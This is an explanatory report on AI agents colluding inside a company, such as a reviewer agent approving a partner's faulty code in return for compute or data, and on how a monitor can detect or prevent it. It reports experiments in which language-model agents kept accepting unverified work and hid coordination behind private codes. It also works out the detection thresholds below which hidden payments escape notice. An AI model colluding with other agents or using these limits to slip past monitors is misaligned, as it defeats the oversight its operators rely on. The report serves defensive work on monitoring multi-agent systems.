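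Tirole argues that hidden bargains rest on future dealings, so a natural remedy is *rotation*, or regularly changing who works with whom. The company can work out how often to rotate agents from the condition given earlier for sellers to keep prices high. In the earlier example, an agent whose partner always noticed cheating would keep the bargain if it gave the next round's profit a weight of at least 0.4. Suppose the agent normally uses a weight of 0.9. If there is a 50% chance that the company separates the pair after each round, the weight falls to 0.45 and the bargain survives. If the chance is 60%, the weight falls to 0.36 and the bargain fails.

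Rotation can also help when there is no bargain. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that agencies rotate staff partly because regulators can gradually adopt the outlook of the industry they oversee. B could similarly become lenient towards a useful colleague.

*Sticky Collusion* tested what happens after an AI agent gets a new partner. It took 15 colluding pairs from each of three models and continued the same histories under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work:

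| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and a notice says so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for each violation, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, and a fresh agent replaces one partner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

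The zeros for replacement are misleading on their own, because a round counts as collusive only if both agents accept, and the newcomers always refused. The remaining partners still ignored the rule and accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts, in the order of the table.

When the rewards continued, the newcomers soon learned to accept too. Collusion formed again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini. Pairs of entirely fresh agents colluded that quickly in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. DeepSeek pairs always resumed colluding, whether or not one partner remembered the past. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model.

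These results suggest that a company should remove the reason for collusion as well as change the partners. Erasing only part of the agents' memories did not reliably stop collusion, which continued in eight of nine combinations of model and erased material. But when the experimenters let complete logs through, so that agents could follow the rule, former colluders rejected almost all of the faulty work planted in the test. In the running example, the company might stop rewarding A for quick approvals, if that reward is why A wants them.

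The collusion in this study was a shared habit of ignoring a rule that was impossible to follow, which may differ from trading favours. In smaller tests with GPT-6-Luna, colluding agents never lied to an auditor to protect a partner. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked them to accept it in return for an earlier acceptance, they agreed in only 2 of 27 cases. A bargain based on valuable gifts might be harder or easier to end than this habit.

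Rotation and memory wipes also destroy useful knowledge. A new reviewer has to learn how A's code works, and erasing B's memory removes what B had learned about its own research. The company also loses the tips and careful work that agents give because they expect to work together again.

### Deposits and rewards for reporting

A company can pay agents to reveal a hidden bargain instead of looking for it from outside. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for groups of robots and other machines. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. The system's manager can use the deposits to reward agents that report collusion, and penalises the agents they identify. The paper reports results close to those of a system without collusion, both in simulations and in tests with physical machines.

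Suppose B expects to gain another $60 from its bargain with A. A $100 reward would make reporting A more profitable. But A could first demand $50 from B as security, which B would lose if it reported the bargain. The reward would then have to exceed $110. Liu and colleagues also expect agents to accuse innocent partners, or to collect the proceeds of collusion before reporting it. To discourage false accusations, the researchers require a deposit with every report, which the reporter loses if the report proves invalid.

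Someone still has to decide whether a report is true. If B can point to faults that it noticed and ignored, its report is better evidence than any estimate of what A's gifts were worth. If B became lenient without a deal, it may have nothing to report. The scheme could also discourage honest exchanges, because agents may refuse help that a partner could later describe as a bribe.

Rewards for confession have worked against human cartels. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. They also discuss an experiment in which simple learning programs stopped colluding over prices as the penalty grew. The language models in *Sticky Collusion* responded much less reliably to a penalty, though the paper tested only one penalty size.

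A scheme that works in theory may therefore fail with AI agents. Liu and colleagues assume that agents compare payoffs and choose the larger one. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) points out that the classical standards for resisting coalitions do not capture collusion that emerges as agents learn. A company would have to test whether its own agents report each other when reporting gives them the larger payoff.

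### Isolation or voluntary exchange

A company could avoid these problems by forbidding agents to exchange anything. This *isolation* prevents in-kind payments, whatever their value, as long as the agents can't find another channel. It also keeps reviewers independent, so one agent's mistaken advice is less likely to affect the agent that checks its work.

But isolation also ends honest exchanges. In the running example, A's gifts cost it about $4.40 and were worth up to $254 to B. Without them, B would have to rent compute, pay for its own test of the two approaches and work without A's dataset. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that an economy of AI agents completely sealed off from the human economy would be useless.

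The choice depends on how much harm collusion could do. Suppose an average pair's exchanges save the company $250 over a period in which a colluding pair would cost it $3,000. A complete ban is worthwhile only if more than

$250 / $3,000 ≈ 8%

of pairs collude. If a colluding pair could cause $300,000 of damage, for example by approving faulty code in a payment system, the threshold falls below 0.1%. The company might therefore isolate the reviewers of its most important code and let other agents trade.

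Voluntary exchange also gives the monitor a better record of what agents exchange, because agents that can get help through an approved channel have less reason to look for a hidden one. A ban is simpler to enforce, since any transfer is a violation, but it may push exchanges out of view, where the unsanctioned board in the OpenAI incident stayed until someone discovered it.

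## Whether the valuation gap sets a hard limit on detection

Most of the remedies in the last section either block honest exchanges or change how agents work. A company might prefer to leave its agents alone and collect a longer record. That would reduce only those of the monitor's errors that average out over many transfers, and some never do.

### When no test can work

Suppose honest pairs of agents produce each possible record exactly as often as colluding pairs like A and B do. Any test that raises an alarm for some records and not others would then flag honest and colluding pairs at the same rate. If it flags 1% of honest pairs, it also flags 1% of colluding pairs, so its *power*, the share of real cases it catches, equals its false-alarm rate. An alarm would also give the monitor no evidence about whether a pair colludes, because if 2% of all pairs collude, 2% of the flagged pairs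 do too.

No amount of data or computation gets around this argument, but its premise is hard to satisfy. The innocent explanation has to make the record as likely as the corrupt one does. It isn't enough for the explanation to be possible, as it was for Tirole's contractor who said he hired an official for his talent. Suppose half of colluding pairs, but only a tenth of honest ones, exchange gifts just before important reviews. Every such pair can offer an innocent explanation, but the pattern is five times as common among colluders, so seeing it should raise the monitor's estimate that a pair is colluding from 2% to about 9%.

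The argument also applies only to what the monitor observes. Two explanations that fit the transfer log equally well may predict different results from a blind second review.

### Collusion that audits of single agents miss

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, give an exact example from auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each spread their bids evenly between $0 and $1. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages 67 cents. If they always bid the same amount, it averages 50 cents, so the seller loses a quarter of its revenue even though each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases.

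A test that examines one bidder at a time will therefore flag these colluders exactly as often as honest bidders, however many auctions it covers. Xu and colleagues prove this for any test based on a single agent's bids or prices, provided that whatever links the bidders changes every round. If the link persisted, each bidder's own record would contain a detectable pattern. In their simulations, tests that compared the two bidders could detect the collusion every time. They stress that the result does not rule out detection in general, since other researchers have built effective tests from bidding records.

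A monitor could make the same mistake by auditing A and B separately. If a quarter of the code B reviews comes from A, B could approve 95% of A's code and 75% of everyone else's and still have an ordinary overall approval rate of 80%. A's total gifts might also look ordinary. The monitor could find the connection only with a record of who gave to whom and whose code B approved.

Agents can also behave alike without any agreement. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions, each under three prompts. After the researchers controlled for everything the bidders could see about each order, bids from two copies of the same model were still slightly correlated (0.053 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation between different models was almost zero. So if A and B run on the same model, the monitor should expect them to behave somewhat alike even when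 they are honest.

### How far repetition helps

Suppose the monitor estimates the overpayment in each transfer from A to B, with a typical error of σ (sigma). If overestimating one transfer makes overestimating another no more or less likely, the errors are *independent* and tend to cancel out as more estimates are averaged. The average of *n* estimates has a typical error of σ/√n. Honest agents may settle anywhere in the fair range, so σ has to include this variation as well as the monitor's own mistakes.

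The monitor raises an alarm when the average estimate is too high to be a likely accident. To flag only 1% of honest pairs, it has to set the alarm at 2.33 typical errors above zero. For an 80% chance of triggering that alarm, the true average overpayment has to be another 0.84 typical errors higher. The smallest average overpayment that the monitor can reliably detect is therefore

3.17 × σ/√n

If σ is $50, this threshold is $158 for a single transfer and about $16 each over 100 transfers. Colluders must therefore pay less per transfer when the record is longer, but the total they can pay grows with √n, from $158 for one transfer to about $1,600 for 100.

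A pair that overpays by just under the threshold still has almost an 80% chance of triggering the alarm, and a pair that overpays by about three-quarters of the threshold has a 50% chance.

*Shared error* pushes every estimate in the same direction, so it does not average out. An outdated price for compute is one example. If the typical size of the shared error is τ (tau), the threshold becomes

3.17 × √(τ² + σ²/n)

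The table shows how a shared error of only $10 changes the results:

| Transfers | Threshold per transfer, no shared error | Total | Threshold per transfer, $10 shared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $158 | $158 | $162 | $162 |
| 10 | $50 | $500 | $59 | $590 |
| 100 | $16 | $1,600 | $35 | $3,500 |
| 1,000 | $5 | $5,000 | $32 | $32,000 |

With shared error, the threshold never falls below about $32. It drops from $162 to $35 over the first 100 transfers, but by only about $3 more over the next 900. From then on, the total that colluders can hide grows almost in proportion to the number of transfers.

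A monitor that did not account for shared error would set its alarm threshold for 100 transfers at about $12 and flag 15% of honest pairs instead of 1%. These false alarms would tend to cluster, because a wrong price for compute affects every pair that trades it.

### What comparison pairs can and cannot remove

Comparison pairs help because some shared errors affect every pair. Suppose the $10 error combines a typical error of $8 that is the same for all pairs with one of $6 that is specific to each pair. (Errors from separate sources combine by their squares, and 8² + 6² = 10².) If the monitor subtracts the average result for comparison pairs from the result for A and B, the $8 error disappears.

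The $6 error remains, and the comparison pairs add errors of their own. With *k* comparison pairs and *n* transfers for each pair, the threshold is

3.17 × √[($6² + σ²/n) × (1 + 1/k)]

Over 100 transfers, eight comparison pairs lower the threshold from $35 to about $26. A single comparison pair leaves it at $35, because the errors it adds are as large as the one it removes. Even with unlimited transfers, eight comparison pairs cannot bring the threshold below about $20.

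An error can be specific to A and B because they work on related projects, one of them bargains better, or A supplies something no other agent has. In the earlier example, the averages of honest pairs typically differed by $40. That difference alone would keep the threshold above $127 per exchange, no matter how long the record is.

Xu and colleagues found a similar floor in a real market. On the Ethereum blockchain, specialised bidders compete for the right to assemble each new block of transactions. Using 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days, the researchers measured how closely each pair's bids moved together. They then looked for the lowest correlation a monitor could use as a threshold while flagging no more than 5% of pairs.

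For 55 pairs with long records, using about 30 times as many auctions reduced the correlation that chance could explain from 0.15 to 0.03. But the threshold fell only from 0.91 to 0.89, because many pairs did bid alike. In some pairs, both bidders were the same company lawfully bidding under different names. Removing known cases of this lowered the threshold to 0.81. Also removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered it to 0.50, though that step assumes such pairs share equipment.

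These bidders were not language models, and nobody has confirmed that all the remaining pairs were honest. Still, the data show that a longer record may only let us measure the differences between pairs more precisely, without explaining them. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count a market's independent decision-makers instead of trying to tell lawful coordination from conspiracy. A company can make this count more easily because it can look up which of its agents share a model, a memory or a set of instructions.

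The comparison pairs also have to include honest agents that look suspicious. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests methods of detecting collusion from models' internal activity. Its honest groups include agents that coordinate innocently in a private channel and agents that refuse an instruction to collude. A monitor whose alarm threshold is based only on pairs that rarely talk or trade would flag too many honest pairs that do so often.

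The monitor can remove more of the pair-specific error by comparing A and B with themselves. Suppose it has 100 transfers from before B became A's reviewer and 100 from afterwards. The smallest detectable change is then

3.17 × $50 × √(2/100) ≈ $22

This figure keeps falling as the record grows only if the pair-specific error stays the same. If A and B began a joint project the same week B became A's reviewer, the monitor could mistake the project's effects for payment.

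### Why several AI appraisers may be little better than one

A monitor might ask several language models to value each gift and then average their answers. This would work well if the models made unrelated mistakes, but recent studies suggest that they often make the same ones.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Apart from each model's overall bias, about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors came from mistakes that it repeated whenever it answered the same question. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced its error by only 1.7% in the median case. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. When five copies of a model discussed their answers, their disagreement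 fell by 93%, but their accuracy barely improved. Close agreement among appraisers is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

The effect of an appraiser's repeated mistakes on a monitor depends on whether A keeps giving the same thing. If A gives B compute every week, the appraiser will misprice it the same way each time, so the estimates will have a shared error. If A gives 100 different things, most of these mistakes will average out, leaving only the appraiser's overall bias. Averaging estimates from several models does not remove that bias if they all err in the same direction. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main test, every model's estimates were too high on average.

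Their models were fairly small and did not use extended reasoning, but studies of frontier models point the same way. If *k* appraisers are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they provide as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent appraisers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them worth about 1.4 independent judges. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77, which by the same formula would make three models worth about 1.2. With that correlation, asking three appraisers instead of one would reduce a typical error from $50 to $46. Three independent appraisers would reduce it to $29.

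The causes of these shared errors are unclear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were more common among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found them even between language models and a different type of AI judge. The task also matters, since different models' bids in Xu and colleagues' auctions were almost unrelated. Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasts correlate because competent models approach the same right answer, while bidding has no such answer. Valuing a gift seems closer to forecasting than to bidding.

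The way a good is described can also bias several appraisers at once. In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) asked frontier models to price a necklace that had cost $2.43. All six models gave prices 2.2 to 3.9 times as high when the description placed the wearer in formal clothes instead of casual clothes in a recycling yard. In a version with photographs, four models were told to ignore clothing and setting, but this clearly reduced the effect in only one, and most of it remained. The experiment used one necklace and about ten sessions per condition, and the descriptions also differed in a few other details. Still, agent A could exploit an effect like this by describing a valuable dataset as leftover scraps, so the monitor should write the description itself, from storage logs and the files.

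Appraisers may also have preferences about whose goods they are valuing. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude models favoured their developer in their answers to two questions, while GPT models showed no such bias. A panel of appraisers from one developer could share such a preference.

Language models can also understate the uncertainty in their estimates. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) found that they priced houses almost as accurately as standard statistical models but gave price ranges that were too narrow. If the monitor's estimate of its typical error were half the true value, a test designed to flag 1% of honest pairs would flag about 12%.

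Mixing very different models helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The monitor can also test its appraisers on goods with known values, such as GPU-hours the company recently rented. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, a correction based on known answers removed the overall bias but not the mistakes on particular questions. So a monitor that has checked its prices for compute can't assume its prices for data are right.

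### When the payments are irregular

The thresholds assume that A overpays by a similar amount throughout the record. If only ten of 100 transfers contain a hidden payment, of $100 each, the average overpayment is $10, which is below the $16 threshold even without shared error. But if the monitor had decided in advance to examine the ten transfers that preceded important reviews, and those ten contained the payments, the average overpayment would be $100 against a threshold of $50, and the monitor would probably detect the payments. Recording which decisions were pending at the time of each transfer can therefore help more than collecting extra transfers.

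Colluders can also adapt to the monitor. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn which patterns bring penalties, then add noise or vary their methods over time. They also note that in new uses of AI, nobody may know what honest behaviour looks like, so the monitor would have no reliable basis for comparison.

The formulas work best when no single gift dominates the record. The tip with a one-in-ten chance of saving B $1,000 would have a σ of $300 if the monitor judged it by its result. Reaching the same threshold would take 36 times as many such tips as ordinary gifts with a σ of $50.

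### Colluders also have to value their gifts

Colluders may not know what their gifts are worth to each other, which can make a bargain harder to reach. Suppose B wants at least $100 worth of help before it approves faulty code, and the approval is worth $60 to A. Each GPU-hour A gives B costs A $1 in displaced work. B knows whether an hour is worth $5 or $2 to it, but A thinks the two values are equally likely.

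| A's offer | Chance that B accepts | A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 50% | 0.5 × ($60 − $20) = $20 |
| 50 hours | 100% | $60 − $50 = $10 |

A does better by offering 20 hours, so the deal fails half the time, even though B would have accepted 50 hours and A would still have gained $10. If A knew what the hours were worth to B, they would always reach a deal, and A would gain $25 on average. A could start low and raise its offer, but B would then have a reason to hold out, and the monitor might see them haggling.

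*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) analyses a similar problem in a company. A supervisor who knows a worker's costs only roughly offers the worker a secret deal to mislead the principal. To keep as much of the gain as possible, the supervisor may propose a deal that wastes some of what the two could have gained together. This helps the principal, because a less profitable deal is easier to prevent. The formula with λ assumed that secret deals have a cost, whereas in this model the cost results from the supervisor's uncertainty about the worker.

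If the supervisor knows the worker's costs exactly, this protection disappears. The two can collude as if they were one person, and the supervisor's reports become useless to the principal. A supervisor who knows nothing about the worker is equally useless, so the principal does best with one who is partly informed.

AI agents may know more about each other than a human supervisor and worker do, for example because they can read each other's logs and job queues. A principal could make collusion harder by hiding this information, but that would also make it harder for honest agents to offer useful help. The friction is weakest for compute, which has public prices, and probably strongest for tips, whose value depends on what B already believes.

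A principal can also create uncertainty on purpose. Suppose B earns a $50 bonus for each fault it reports, A's faulty code needs B's approval, and the approval is worth $100 to A. If help worth $1 to B costs A $1, A can offer B slightly more than $50 of help and gain almost $50 every time. Now suppose the company secretly sets each bonus at $20 or $80 with equal probability. A does best by offering slightly more than $20, and B rejects half of its offers. The average bonus is still $50, whereas a fixed bonus would have to be at least $100 to stop every deal.

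*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies this idea for criminals who bribe investigators to destroy evidence. It finds that random incentives can help, but the benefit depends on what the two sides already hide from each other. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018) reaches a stronger result, in which the principal completely removes the harm from collusion by creating uncertainty. Both results are theoretical, and a language model that does not care about its bonus would not respond as they predict.

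### Whether the undetected amount can buy a favour

A payment that escapes detection harms the principal only if it is large enough to buy something harmful. Suppose A gives B one gift for each lenient review, and each faulty approval costs the company $250 in repairs. With the same errors as before (a σ of $50 and a τ of $10), the damage depends heavily on B's price:

| Overpayment B wants for each lenient review | Reviews before the monitor has an 80% chance of detecting the pattern | Repairs by then |
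|---|---|---|
| $100 | About 3 | $750 |
| $40 | About 42 | $10,500 |
| $20 | It never does | No limit |

If every agent charged $100 for a favour, the valuation gap would matter little. But nobody has measured what language-model reviewers would charge, and the price could be close to zero, since some models favour a generous or familiar partner without asking for anything. A bonus for reporting real faults would raise the price, because a reviewer who stayed silent would lose the bonus.

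One-off bribes are harder to catch because the monitor can't average over many transactions. A single overpayment of $100 would usually escape a test with a threshold of $162. If it bought approval for faulty code in a payment system, the damage could be thousands of times the overpayment.

### Observing and intervening

The valuation gap sets a hard limit on detection for a monitor that only observes. If honest exchanges would produce the same records as often as hidden payments would, no test on those records can tell the two apart. If honest pairs differ from each other for reasons the monitor cannot measure, it cannot reliably detect an overpayment that is small compared with those differences. A longer record helps with neither problem. The monitor can still detect large, steady payments, and it can lower the limit by observing something new, such as the dates of gifts or a second reviewer's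 verdicts.

A monitor that can intervene doesn't face the same limit, because it can create situations in which honest and corrupt agents would behave differently. In Denamganaï's experiment, a model that read only the suspected sender's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets, but a test that reworded messages picked out the markets with a private code.

Hiding A's name from B on a random half of A's submissions has a similar advantage. Bias in the monitor's prices doesn't affect this test, because it compares only B's approval rates with and without A's name. If B approves about 80% of code, the monitor can reliably detect a gap of about 18 percentage points with 100 submissions in each half, and about 6 points with 1,000. Unlike the $32 threshold, the smallest detectable gap keeps shrinking as the record grows.

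But even a clear gap would not prove that A had paid B, and the test needs many similar decisions. For a single important release, the company would learn more from an independent review of the code than from any estimate of what A's gifts were worth.
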